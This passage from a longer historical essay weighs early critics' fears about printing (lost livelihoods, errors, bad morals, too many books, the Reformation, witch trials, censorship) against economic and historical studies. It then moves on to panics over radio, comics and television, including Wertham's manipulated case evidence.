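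Some of these lines have changed in the retelling. Lee opens by quoting de Strata's best-known remark as "The pen is a virgin" but "the printing press is a whore". In the English translation, de Strata describes Writing as a woman: "She is a maiden with a pen, a harlot in print." He then blames the presses for corrupting her. Lee also takes from the poem the phrase that Venice was "stuffed with books". De Strata attributes those words to ignorant admirers of print, and replies that the city has never had so few books.

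Gesner's complaint has also been misreported. It was about the state of scholarship, and he was not the first to make it. Vaughan Bell's article for Slate suggests that he may have been the first to raise the alarm about information overload, and describes him as calling the abundance harmful "to the mind".

Hieronimo Squarciafico, an editor who worked for Venetian printers, could see both sides of printing, but he seems like an enemy of it when people quote only his line "Abundance of books makes men less studious." Walter Ong dates the line to 1477, yet in that year Squarciafico was writing enthusiastically about the books he was helping to publish. By 1481 he was less sure. In a letter he wrote in the name of a dead scholar, great authors argue about printing in the afterlife. Some praise it, others complain that illiterate men have taken it over, and others fear that their works will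 perish unless somebody prints them.

### What became of the scribes

Critics complained about lost livelihoods, errors, bad morals and too many books. De Strata was right that scribes would lose work to printing, but he probably dated the loss too early. Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023) gives an estimate of 50,000 manuscripts a year in Europe when Gutenberg's Bible appeared, and says the number rose for another couple of decades before it collapsed. The drop came sooner in the German Empire. Leu (2017), in *Series: Book Printing in Europe*, reports that printed books outnumbered handwritten ones there from 1469, and that manuscript production fell between 1470 and 1490 to less than 30% of its level in the 1460s.

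Nobody knows how many scribes lost their living. Lee points out that rich collectors kept ordering manuscripts for decades, and that some scribes changed trades. Zacharias Callierges, a Cretan scribe, became a printer and returned to copying when his press failed. Monasteries had more trouble adapting. According to History of Knowledge's *Learning from Early Printed Books* (2019), religious communities ran only about twenty print workshops in this period, and the making of religious books passed from clergy to laypeople. Cheap books could not replace copying for people who, like Trithemius, valued it as a spiritual exercise.

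Trithemius was wrong about paper, however. Most surviving copies of Gutenberg's Bible are on paper, and they are more than 550 years old. Cheap printed sheets did disappear, but mainly because people didn't keep them. Blair's *Too Much to Know* gives the example of 200,000 indulgences (certificates remitting punishment for sins) printed for a Catalan monastery between 1498 and 1500, of which six survive.

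### The same mistake in every copy

Perotti was right that printing spread bad texts. Editors worked in a hurry, often from the first manuscript that came to hand, and a poor edition could succeed because it was first. Lee describes an edition of Ovid, published in Bologna, that was full of mistakes but treasured because it was the first in print. A far better edition appeared in Rome a few months later and was forgotten. Erasmus himself did similar damage with the flawed Greek New Testament he published in 1516. Monfasani quotes the biblical scholar Bruce Metzger, who judged that later editors essentially reproduced Erasmus's text and that scholars' efforts to replace it failed for 400 years.

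Scribes made mistakes too. If 400 scribes each copy a book and make 50 errors, their copies contain 20,000 errors, mostly different ones, and nobody could list them all. A printer who makes 50 errors in an edition of 400 also circulates 20,000 errors, but a critic can correct the whole edition with a list of 50.

Scholars soon began to publish such lists. Perotti brought out his own Pliny in 1473, and his rival Domizio Calderini accused him of corrupting the text in 275 places, citing 400 copies as evidence. The scholar Angelo Poliziano nevertheless used Perotti's edition as the base text for recording how manuscripts differed. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein later argued that texts improved from one printed edition to the next in this way. Her critics reply that early printers were too careless and unscrupulous for print to have been so reliable. The long use of Erasmus's Greek text supports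 the critics, at least in suggesting that improvement was slow. Nobody set up the supervision Perotti had asked for, so any improvement happened without it.

### Who could afford Ovid

De Strata's moral warning is much harder to test, because he never said how far he expected standards to fall. But he exaggerated when he claimed that printers sold suggestive books so cheaply that "anyone and everyone" bought them in abundance. Leu reports that a German journeyman lived on about one guilder a month, while an unbound missal cost two to four guilders. In Venice, the first printed Pliny would have cost a foreman a month's wages. Leu thinks a broader public could not afford even an occasional book until the 1520s.

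In 1473, then, the girl reading Ovid almost certainly had a rich father. Ovid was also one of the school authors whom printers reissued again and again, so many of his readers were boys learning Latin, as boys had done from manuscripts for centuries. Some churchmen made the opposite prediction. The friar Bernardino da Feltre thought print had shed so much light that nobody had an excuse for sin any longer. Lee reports that books of hours, which are prayer books for laypeople, were by far the most common books in homes, though owning a prayer book is weak evidence of virtue. There is no measure of behaviour that could decide between the two men. (Religious war, witch trials and censorship are more serious matters, and de Strata's fear that laypeople would interpret the Bible for themselves belongs with them.)

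### How readers coped with too many books

Complaints about too many books are much older than printing. The Roman philosopher Seneca mocked people who collected more books than they could read. In 1255 the friar Vincent of Beauvais justified his vast compilation by citing the great number of books, the shortness of time and the "slipperiness of memory".

Printing did make the problem bigger. Blair reports that a typical French royal magistrate of the late fifteenth century owned about 60 books. A century later the essayist Montaigne had about a thousand, which was exceptional, and in the early eighteenth century Montesquieu had more than three thousand. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* estimates that the rate of book production doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years afterwards, though the data on manuscripts are poor.

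In *Too Much to Know*, Blair nevertheless argues that the main cause was a new appetite for collecting information, which she calls "info-lust". Botanists knew of about 500 plant species in 1550 and 6,000 in 1623. Most of the new species came from Europe and the Levant, where naturalists had started looking more closely at plants, rather than from the Americas. Collections of quotations likewise grew mainly because compilers took more from authors they already knew, such as Cicero and Ovid. Her argument weakens the case for blaming the press alone, but the appetite is hard to separate from the cheap books and plentiful paper that fed it.

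Readers coped by finding ways to use a book without reading all of it. Alphabetical indexes had existed since the thirteenth century, and printers now advertised them on title pages. The *Adages* of 1508 came with a list of 257 topics in no useful order, and one frustrated owner numbered them and wrote an alphabetical index. Gesner told readers of his 1551 book on animals to consult it from time to time, since reading it from beginning to end would be tedious.

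Reference books collected quotations and examples under headings, which saved their buyers some reading. They became enormous. Blair compares one from 1503, which had 430,000 words, with one from 1631, which had 10 million.

Scholars also made their own collections by copying useful passages into notebooks. The Jesuit Francesco Sacchini recommended copying each passage twice, once in the order of reading and once under a topic. Vincent Placcius, a professor in Hamburg, hung slips of paper on labelled hooks in a special cabinet so that he could rearrange them. To avoid copying, Gesner cut passages out of printed books, and he advised anyone who tried this to buy two copies of each book. The Italian scholar Girolamo Cardano claimed that he could put a book in order in three days by cutting and pasting, while recopying it might take a year.

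Critics then complained about remedies such as dictionaries. The French scholar Pierre-Daniel Huet wrote in a book of 1722 that "all the sciences today are reduced to dictionaries". The librarian Gabriel Naudé, who recommended reference books, told of a respected scholar who owned fifty dictionaries and copied more than a page from one of them. The scholar told a friend that readers would think the passage had taken him two days. Plato's King Thamus had predicted that readers would seem wise without being wise, and this scholar knew he was giving that impression.

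### Is a harm that people adapt to a false alarm?

Baillet warned that barbarism would follow unless people sorted the good books from the bad. People did a great deal of sorting, and barbarism did not follow, so a defender could argue that Baillet was right and that readers took his advice.

This defence is doubtful because readers would almost certainly have done the sorting without Baillet's warning. Indexes and compilations were centuries older than his preface, and scholars used them to save time, whether or not they feared a decline into barbarism. His prediction therefore looks like a false alarm, as far as anyone can judge what would have happened without the warning.

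Gesner was describing a smaller harm that already existed. Suppose a physician in 1450 can search every medical book in his town in a day. His great-grandson has so many books that the same search would take thirty days, but indexes cut it to two. The harm to the great-grandson is the extra day and the price of the indexes, not the full thirty days, and he also has far more to learn from. Adaptation reduced the harm Gesner described but did not eliminate it, so his complaint was not a false alarm.

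### Cities with and without a press

De Strata also wrote that the presses were making Venice "a city without cash and without a heart". In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar tested something close to the claim about cash by asking whether European cities that had a press by 1500 grew faster over the next century than cities that did not. He measured growth by population because few income figures survive for individual cities. Deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who usually came for work and higher wages.

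Dittmar had reasons to expect an effect. The price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and printers sold arithmetic textbooks and manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest and keep accounts. Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, and carrying them about 360 kilometres could add 20% to the price. Much of the benefit therefore stayed near the press, and some of it went to people who never bought a book (a positive externality).

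After allowing for size, ports, rivers, universities and other influences, he found that cities with early presses grew more between 1500 and 1600, ending the century about 21% larger than similar cities without them (a difference of 0.19 in the natural logarithm of 1600 population divided by 1500 population). The same cities had shown no significant advantage between 1400 and 1500.

Printers might still have picked cities that were about to boom, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affected whether a city got a press but had no other connection with its later growth. The method for casting type was a trade secret, and most early printers had trained in Mainz or learned from someone who had, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early. Before printing, these cities had not grown significantly faster than more distant ones, and they were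 no more likely to have a university.

Each unit of distance (on a logarithmic scale) lowered the chance of an early press by 0.06 and growth between 1500 and 1600 by about 0.03. If distance affected growth only through presses, having a press raised growth by 0.03 divided by 0.06, or about 0.5. With unrounded figures, Dittmar gets 0.58, an advantage of 78 percentage points. The 60% faster growth in his summary lies between this estimate and the simpler one.

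As a check, he repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect for any of them. That is reassuring, but the estimate for Mainz is very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a gain of about 1% to more than a tripling. Ports also account for most of the advantage. Among the 202 cities with complete records, the 16 ports with presses grew far more than the 29 ports without them, while inland cities with presses had only a small advantage that could be due to chance. The evidence for a benefit is good, but the 60% figure is shaky and may reflect harbours more than printing in general.

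Other economic historians doubt that the press made much difference to the economy as a whole. Dittmar cites Gregory Clark, who called the effect "unmeasurably small" because books were a minor part of what people produced and bought. Joel Mokyr also thinks the overall effect was small, although he ranks the press among the most important inventions for making knowledge cheaper to obtain.

Both sides could be right, since a city can grow by drawing people who would otherwise have moved to another city. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century, but this assumes that presses did not slow growth elsewhere. The evidence counts against de Strata's claim that presses impoverish a city, particularly a port like Venice, but it doesn't show that Europeans in general became richer.

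### The four questions

| Complaint | Did the change happen? | Did printing cause it? | How large was it? | Whose loss was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost livelihoods | Yes | Almost certainly | German manuscript output fell by more than 70%; the number of ruined scribes is unknown | Scribes and copying monks |
| Errors | Yes | Partly; editors made the errors and presses multiplied them | Serious for some texts, occasionally for centuries | Readers of bad editions |
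| Bad morals | No good evidence | Unknown | Unknown, but few people could buy books in 1473 | People who shared de Strata's standards |
| Overload | Yes, but not barbarism | Partly; it was older than print | Moderate, once readers had indexes and reference books | Scholars who hoped to master everything |

The critics were best at predicting harm to their own trades, which they knew well, and worst at predicting what other people would do with books. De Strata sneered that thanks to printing "asses go to school", and for a small sum men could become doctors in three years.

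Thomas Platter, born in Switzerland in 1499, had the kind of career that de Strata had predicted and thought a disgrace. Dittmar recounts that Platter wandered penniless across Europe and started school at eighteen. He then worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a professor and a printer.

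## Printing: religious conflict, witch trials and censorship

The gravest harms that historians have connected with the press are the religious wars that followed the Reformation and the witch trials, in which courts put about 45,000 people to death. Both came after the first critics of printing had complained about it, and those critics barely mentioned either danger. De Strata came closest, because he feared laypeople interpreting the Bible.

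### Presses and the Reformation

For more than half a century the Catholic Church was one of the printers' best customers. It ordered ordinances, indulgences, prayer books and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and many monasteries gave printers room to work (Rubin 2012, *Printing and Protestants*). Dickinson (2026), a legal scholar who argues in *Law Proofing the Future* against laws aimed at particular technologies, describes a cycle in which the authorities marvelled at the press, then feared it, then legislated. The dates fit this cycle only loosely, because popes were already acting against heretical printing in 1479, while the Church was still buying from printers.

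In October 1517 Martin Luther, a friar and professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, attacked the trade in indulgences in his Ninety-five Theses. He circulated them privately at first, but printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel soon printed them. Between 1517 and 1520 he wrote 30 works, which sold more than 300,000 copies. A typical Protestant pamphlet had about eight pages, so it was cheap and easy to hide. Most people could not read, but they could hear pamphlets read aloud, and pedlars called out the titles of broadsheets that carried insulting pictures of the pope. Books were expensive to transport and there was no copyright, so pamphlets usually spread when printers in other towns copied them.

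Protestants were sure that printing had helped them. Luther called it "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace", and First Things' *The Typographical Reformation* quotes the English writer John Foxe as one of many who agreed. Later historians have compared Luther with Jan Hus, a Bohemian preacher who challenged the Church a century earlier but whose movement never spread far. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) cites Hajo Holborn's 1942 argument that Hus's followers failed partly because they had no comparable means of spreading his ideas. But Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who wrote a classic history of the printed book, called the idea that the press gave birth to the Reformation "ridiculous".

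Of the leading German printing centres of the 1470s, 70% had adopted the Reformation by 1530, compared with about a third of all German-speaking cities. But printers may have chosen cities that would have welcomed Luther anyway. To deal with this, Rubin collected data on whether cities across western and central Europe had a press by 1500 and whether they were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600.

In the raw figures, cities with a press were less likely to turn Protestant. Printers preferred large cities, which were less likely to convert. Rubin adjusted for population, bishops, universities, trade, political independence and distance from Wittenberg and from Zurich, where the reformer Huldrych Zwingli preached. After these adjustments, cities with an early press were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600. There was no clear difference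 in 1530, when pamphlets should have mattered most.

Rubin suspected that the Church's own use of printing was hiding the effect, because cities with many clergy attracted printers and also resisted reform. So he used distance from Mainz as an instrument for early printing, as Dittmar did in his study of city growth. He estimated that an early press raised the chance that a city was Protestant by 52 percentage points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. The published version of the study, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014), gives the 1600 effect as at least 29 points.

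The much larger estimates depend on the assumption that being near Mainz affected a city's religion only through its presses. Rubin found some support for this assumption, since distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had bishops or governed themselves. But he also reports weaker results from another statistical method, including a negative estimate for 1600 that could be due to chance. There is fairly good evidence that presses helped the Reformation in its first decades, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and it may have disappeared by 1600.

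### The religious wars

Wars that began between Catholics and Protestants killed enormous numbers of people. France had a series of civil wars between 1562 and 1598. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed perhaps a fifth of the people of the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of German and neighbouring states, mostly through hunger and disease.

Rubin measured which cities became Protestant but did not measure which went to war. To hold printing responsible for the wars, we would also need to know how much of the fighting came from the religious split and how much of the split would have happened without presses. Nobody has convincingly estimated either.

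A challenge to the Church could lead to war in Europe even before the printing press. After the Church burned Hus in 1415, his followers in Bohemia fought off five crusades between 1420 and 1431. But they did not win over much of the rest of Europe. Printing probably made the most difference by spreading the later split in the Church over a larger area.

Printing also doesn't explain when the wars happened. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism, and the Holy Roman Empire then avoided a general religious war for about sixty years, even though its presses were printing more polemic than ever. After war broke out, Catholic France eventually joined the Protestant side to weaken the Habsburgs, the Catholic family that ruled Austria and Spain. Printing probably helped make wars on this scale possible, but rulers decided whether to fight them.

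People disagreed about whether the religious split was itself a harm. A pope would have called it a catastrophe, while the Protestant writer John Foxe thought it God's work. The deaths are easier to judge. Many of the dead were villagers who had never bought a pamphlet, so insofar as printing contributed to their deaths, those deaths were an externality.

### A handbook for hunting witches

Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. People had believed in harmful magic for centuries, but medieval authorities prosecuted suspected witches only occasionally. In the fifteenth century, theologians and inquisitors developed a more alarming theory that witches had made pacts with the devil and were conspiring against Christian society.

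Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, turned this theory into a manual. His *Malleus maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Witches") appeared in Speyer in 1487. It explained what witches did and how to investigate, question and convict them. Kramer wanted ordinary judges as well as Church courts to try witches, and he approved of methods that courts normally restricted or forbade, including torture, hearsay and indefinite detention. He resented Church authorities for obstructing his earlier prosecutions.

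Three sociologists tested whether printing this manual helped spread the trials. Using data from 1400 to 1679, they looked for the year of the first witch trial in each of 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire. About a quarter of the cities held at least one trial. The sociologists measured exposure to the new theory by counting editions of the *Malleus*. Printers in nine cities issued 28 editions, in one wave up to 1520 and another from 1574 to 1620.

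On average, printers had issued 1.09 editions in the previous ten years. When that number rose to 2.82 (one standard deviation higher), the odds that a city would hold its first trial rose by about 30%. The starting odds were very low, at about one in a thousand for any city in any year, based on roughly 140 first trials in 553 cities over about 250 years. A 30% increase raises this to 1.3 in a thousand, which means about seven new cities per decade instead of five or six. However, the study counted only first trials, and a city's first trial could lead to many more.

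This result is weaker than it looks because it comes entirely from comparing different periods, since the number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year. Anything else that encouraged witch trials across the Empire in the same decades could produce the same pattern, unless the sociologists allowed for it. Cities near a place where the *Malleus* was printed were no more likely to hold trials than distant ones. The sociologists point out that books travel, and that nobody knows how many copies each edition had or where they went. That may explain why distance did not matter, but the study still lacks the comparison between places that makes Rubin's more persuasive.

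Printers might also have reissued the *Malleus* because witch trials had created a market for it. The sociologists reply that only five of the nine cities where it was printed held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489. This is evidence against local demand, but printers could also sell to readers in other cities.

The evidence that cities copied one another is stronger. A city was more likely to start trying witches if places nearby had recently done so. Cities with more direct trading partners (again by one standard deviation) also had 27% higher odds of a first trial. Cities whose partners were well connected had odds about thirteen times as high, though that figure is unreliable because the study's measures of connection overlap.

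Individuals also carried the methods from town to town. In 1484 Kramer advised on a case in Ravensburg, where the court executed two women. A local chaplain who had worked with him then got a better post in nearby Isny and promoted a hunt in the region that led to dozens of executions.

Historians have proposed other causes, including bad harvests, competition between Catholics and Protestants, and governments too weak to restrain local courts. The sociologists found no link between first trials and unusual temperatures or rainfall. First trials were more common in periods with more battles between Catholics and Protestants, but less common in cities close to the fighting, which fits poorly with the theory that rival churches hunted witches to win followers. The results on government were also mixed. Self-governing cities had nearly six times the odds of a first trial that other cities had,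 while members of the Hanseatic League, a northern trading alliance, had 82% lower odds than non-members. The study omits villages and small towns, where many trials took place, so it can't settle the causes of witch-hunting as a whole.

The sociologists claim that print carried the new theory of witchcraft beyond a small circle of clergy to the people who ran town courts. Some documents support this. Nuremberg's city council consulted the *Malleus* in 1489 when it considered charges against local people, and officials in Trier used it to justify trials in the early 1580s. The sociologists do not claim that printing created the fear of witches. Theologians had worked out the theory before they could print it, and trials had begun before the *Malleus* appeared. Printing very probably widened the persecution, but the statistics do not show how many of the 45,000 would otherwise have lived.

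The worst witch hunts, in Würzburg and Bamberg, took place in the 1620s and early 1630s, about 175 years after Gutenberg began printing.

### Did censorship work?

The Church was trying to control printing long before Luther. In 1479 Pope Sixtus IV allowed the rector of the University of Cologne to punish people who printed or sold heretical books. Innocent VIII issued the first general papal rules on printing in 1487, and in 1501 Alexander VI told bishops and inquisitors in parts of Germany to stop the printing of forbidden books. These measures mostly dealt with individual works and authors. The University of Paris published the first formal list of banned books in 1544, and the University of Louvain followed in 1546.

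Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559. More than half of the roughly thousand works it condemned contained nothing against religion, but their authors had left the Catholic faith. After protests from printers and booksellers, the Church published a revised Index in 1564, and it was still updating the list in 1948. Secular rulers also censored books. In England, as Dickinson describes, the Crown licensed printers and had to approve books before publication, and offenders risked fines, prison and mutilation.

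The Catholic Herald's *The Index of Prohibited Books*, a review of a history by Robin Vose, describes the censors' task as impossible once printing had spread. Authors found ways round the censors. Paolo Sarpi, a Venetian, wrote the first published history of the Council of Trent, the Catholic reform council. The book appeared in London under a false name, according to *Beyond Sarpi*, an article about its forbidden readers.

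But Becker and colleagues found that censorship worked better than these stories suggest. They matched the lists of banned authors with a catalogue of books printed in Europe up to 1650, then compared banned authors with others before and after each list appeared. Before the Paris list, an author it named had a 2.3% chance of being printed in a given city in a given decade. The list lowered that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds. The comparison matters because old books go out of fashion whether or not their authors are banned.

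The lists of banned books generally had the most effect in the territory where the authorities issued them. The Paris lists drove printing business to Lyon and other provincial cities, where the University of Paris's theologians could not enforce their rules. Printers had once produced Luther's works even in northern Italy, but production increasingly moved to Protestant parts of northern and eastern Europe. Later lists had no measurable effect on the printing of Protestant authors, although those from Rome and Parma still reduced the printing of other banned authors. By then the Church could no longer reverse the Reformation, but it could limit dissent among Catholics.

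### What censorship cost

Italy led Europe in learning in the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries and then fell behind. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) traces the decline by counting the publications of scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies. Among published scholars active between 1470 and 1539, the median in Italy was 93 publications, including later editions, compared with 53 for Europe as a whole. Between 1680 and 1749, the medians were 27 for Italy and 51 for Europe.

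In the sixteenth century the Church tended to ban the most widely published scholars. Later, the difference in how widely banned and permitted scholars were published narrowed, and the Church banned the work of a smaller share of scholars. Blasutto and de la Croix think talented people had begun to choose safer subjects. They mention Michelangelo Ricci, a capable mathematician in seventeenth-century Rome who gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law, though he may have had other reasons.

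A mathematical model of how knowledge passes from one generation to the next was used to estimate the total effect of censorship. In the model, authors learn from the books they can get, then write books that are either acceptable to the Church or unorthodox. Printers choose which kind to produce based on quality and price. If censors remove some unorthodox books, the next generation has fewer to learn from and writes weaker ones, so more printers turn to orthodox work, and the losses build up over time. Censoring only 18% of unorthodox books in the model reduced the share of unorthodox authors from 52% to 29% over about two centuries.

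By one estimate, average output per Italian scholar would have been 43% higher on a logarithmic scale without censorship (which is not the same as 43% more publications). About half of the loss came from books that people could no longer get, and half from authors and printers moving into safer work. The same estimate finds that output would have been 12% higher if Italian incomes had not fallen over the same period.

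These figures come from a simulation, not from a comparison between similar places with and without censorship. The model shows that moderate censorship could have caused much of Italy's decline, but not that it did, because the model includes other possible causes only through their effect on incomes. The direction of the effect is more certain than the 43% figure, since other studies have found that censorship reduced publishing. One is Comino, Galasso and Graziano's *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, which compares Venetian printers who had specialised in risky books with those who had not, before and after the city tightened its controls in 1547.

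Censorship may also have driven talented people away. *The unintended consequences of censorship* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2022) reports that German cities that defied the Index attracted more famous people. It uses a large biographical dictionary and assumes that people worked where they died. In the earlier paper by Becker and colleagues, which gives figures for 129 of the more important cities, a city gained about 0.2 more famous newcomers for every 100 additional banned books it printed in a decade. The average was about 0.3 newcomers per decade.

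This does not prove that free presses attracted thinkers. A famous reformer who moved to a new city would often have given his banned books to the local printers, so the arrival of thinkers may explain why a city printed more banned books. The link was especially strong for a group of occupations that included religion, as one would expect if this happened often. The same paper reports that cities that printed a larger share of banned books grew faster, but lively commerce might have led a city both to grow quickly and to ignore the censors.

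### The Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman Empire is the usual example of a state that kept out printing. Dickinson gives the traditional account, in which the Ottomans did not print in Arabic script until the eighteenth century and prohibited the printing of Islamic texts until the nineteenth. Many histories add that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death.

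The Ottoman bans on printing may never have existed. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz traced the story to European writers, and no decree banning print survives. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century, so the sultans did not keep all presses out. Armenians and Greeks later printed there too. In 1727 the sultan gave Ibrahim Müteferrika permission to print in Turkish, which was then written in Arabic script, as long as he avoided religious works. He published only seventeen titles and left unsold copies when he died.

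Some scholars think there was little demand for printing, because the Ottoman Empire had a large and respected manuscript trade and Arabic script was difficult to set in type. Others think politics mattered. The economist Metin Coşgel and two colleagues argued in 2012 that sultans relied on religious scholars to justify their rule and did not want to weaken them by allowing mass printing. The two explanations are compatible. The limits on religious printing after 1727 are better documented than the earlier bans.

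Muslims in the Ottoman Empire printed very little for a long time, so the empire gives a rough idea of which harms a society might avoid without much printing. It still had religious violence. Selim I persecuted the Kızılbaş, subjects whose beliefs were close to Shia Islam, before his war with Iran in 1514. The empire had nothing like the German witch hunts, but it also had different courts and different beliefs about the devil, so the lack of a printed witch-hunting manual is only one possible reason.

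### What anyone could have known in 1480

A well-informed churchman in 1480 could have foreseen part of the Reformation. The Hussite wars had ended less than fifty years earlier, so he would have known that heresy could lead to war. The pope's order to Cologne in 1479 shows that the authorities already expected printers to spread heresy. From the Church's point of view, this warning was correct, but it was too vague to indicate that a single author would sell hundreds of thousands of copies in a few years, or that half of Germany would leave the Church.

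The witch trials were a harm of printing that people did not foresee. To predict them, someone would have had to guess that an inquisitor with a grievance would write a manual, that town courts would adopt its methods, and that printers would reprint it a century later, when Europe was divided by religion. Even someone who guessed all this might not have objected, because many educated people believed that witches were real and dangerous, and would have counted a better way of catching them as a benefit of printing.

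The controls available at the time would probably not have stopped Luther. The Empire banned his works in 1521, but by then readers had hundreds of thousands of copies, and his ruler, the Elector of Saxony, protected him. Cologne stayed Catholic even though it was one of Germany's largest printing centres, so local control may have helped in some places. But no authority could enforce a ban in every German city and territory. If Venice had closed its presses as de Strata wanted, its printers could have moved to another city.

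The same controls would not have stopped the *Malleus*, because the people in charge of them supported Kramer. He printed an approval from Cologne's theologians, though some historians suspect that he forged part of it. He also included a bull of 1484 in which Pope Innocent VIII called for action against witches. Innocent issued the first general rules on printing in the year the *Malleus* appeared.

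## Radio, comics and television: why the same alarm keeps returning

Nobody in the fifteenth century checked whether girls who read Ovid behaved worse than girls who did not. When radio, comic books and television reached American and British homes, doctors and psychologists tried to make such comparisons while parents were still worried.

### Radio thrillers

Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. Parents soon complained about what their children heard. A remark printed in *Education by Radio* (1933) describes friends as "perfectly frantic" because the programmes made their children nervous and gave them new fears. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, wrote of radio that "no locks will keep this intruder out". She also noticed that the cinema, the telephone and the cheap paperback had each frightened parents in much the same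 way.

Amy Orben, a psychologist who studies social media and adolescents, quotes Gruenberg in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), an essay on why such worries recur. The essay begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who in 1941 published a study of several hundred children aged 6 to 16. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". In her study, children who heard or watched more of these dramas were more nervous and fearful, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health.

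Preston may have reversed cause and effect. An anxious child who sleeps badly might well listen to more radio, and comparing heavy and light listeners can't show which explanation is right.

Other researchers of the time did not settle the question either. For a doctoral thesis described in Time's *Radio*, John DeBoer questioned 738 children and wired 148 of them to a modified lie detector, which recorded their breathing, pulse, blood pressure and skin resistance. He found that they often had violent physical reactions to radio drama. Those reactions show that the dramas were exciting, which is presumably why children listened, but not that they did any harm. *Classification of Educational Radio Research* (1941) mentions a study of boys in high-delinquency areas, which found that delinquent and law-abiding boys liked about the same programmes. It adds that nobody had yet proved that young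 offenders would have stayed out of trouble without the programmes.

Experts disagreed about the effects of radio violence, and neither side had much research to support its view. Dennis (1998), in *Chills and thrills*, reviewed magazines and journals from the 1930s and 1940s and found that most of the experts they quoted thought radio violence was harmless, or even a healthy release of emotion. But in a speech covered by Time (*Radio crime reporter*), Wayne Coy, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, cited a survey of more than 300 paediatricians, psychologists and other specialists in which 90% thought crime programmes had a bad psychological effect on children. According to Dennis, psychologists did little serious work on media violence until the early 1960s, and by then the worry had moved to television.

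### Wertham's case against comics

In the early 1950s American publishers were selling nearly a billion comic books a year, and more than 90% of children read them. Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who worked with young offenders, argued that crime comics corrupted children. In *Seduction of the Innocent*, Wertham (1954) counted any comic that depicted crime as a crime comic, whether it was set in a city, in the jungle or among "supermen", so his criticism applied to almost every comic on sale. He wanted the government to restrict sales to children, not to censor comics outright.

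The book came out the same year as televised Senate hearings on comics and delinquency, and the sociologist C. Wright Mills praised it in the New York Times. Publishers responded to the pressure by adopting the Comics Code, a system of self-censorship.

Wertham's argument would have been weak even if every case in the book had been accurate. He drew on children who were in trouble and also read comics, but nearly all children read comics. Suppose a town has 1,000 children, of whom 950 read comics and 50 are delinquent. If comics have no effect, we should still expect a psychiatrist who sees only the 50 delinquents to find that 47 or 48 of them read comics.

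Many of the cases were inaccurate. The Library of Congress opened Wertham's papers to researchers generally in 2010, and Carol Tilley, who taught library science at the University of Illinois, went to look for letters from librarians. She compared his case notes with the book and found that many of the children's words had been changed. In a Boing Boing article (2013), she says she had no particular interest in Wertham and was reluctant to write about what she found.

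The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* gives several examples from Tilley's 2012 article. Wertham's book attributes the remarks of one 15-year-old, Carlisle, to five different boys. Carlisle told Wertham that one comic was instructive about burglary, but Wertham left out his comment that he had learned about robbery from films. Wertham presented another boy, who was on probation for sexual abuse, as a Batman devotee. The notes show that this boy preferred Superman and war comics, and that the other boy in the case had previously assaulted him. Wertham also blamed comics for the truancy of a girl called Dorothy, whom he had never met, without mentioning that she belonged to a gang, had run away from home and had trouble reading.

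Tilley found that some of Wertham's evidence was unaltered, but she concluded overall that he "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence" (quoted in SF Encyclopedia, *Wertham, Fredric*).

Wertham's invented evidence discredits him, but it does not show that comics were harmless. Orben points out that adolescent aggression remained a problem after comics were restricted, but it might have been worse without the restrictions. The crime figures of the time don't help much. Pinker pointed to low crime in the 1950s, while Orben refers to a then-recent rise in juvenile delinquency, which could have had causes other than comics. Wertham's warning is best described as unproven.

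Some defenders of comics also had an interest in the outcome. Josette Frank of the Child Study Association repeated the historical argument for staying calm. Frank (1949) predicted that parents would accept comics and radio and learn to use them "as we have learned to use books". But a large comics publisher had hired her as a consultant in 1941, according to Senate testimony quoted by The Comics Detective, a blog on the history of comics. The archivist Linnea Anderson writes that Frank's work backfired on the association during the hearings, and that the association eventually took a harder line on "bad comics".

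### Television arrives in Norwich

In 1954 the BBC suggested that the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, pay for an independent study of television and children. About three million of Britain's fifteen million homes had a set, so researchers could still find plenty of children without one. For *Television and the Child* (1958), Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince tested 4,500 children in London, Portsmouth, Sunderland and Bristol. They paired each child who had television with one who did not, matching them by sex, age, intelligence and social class, and where possible choosing both from the same classroom. This left 1,854 children in the comparison.

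Matching could not remove every difference, since families who bought a set early might have been unusual in other ways. A new transmitter in Norwich let the team check for this. They tested 2,200 children there when hardly any family had television, and a year later compared those whose parents had bought a set with similar children whose parents had not.

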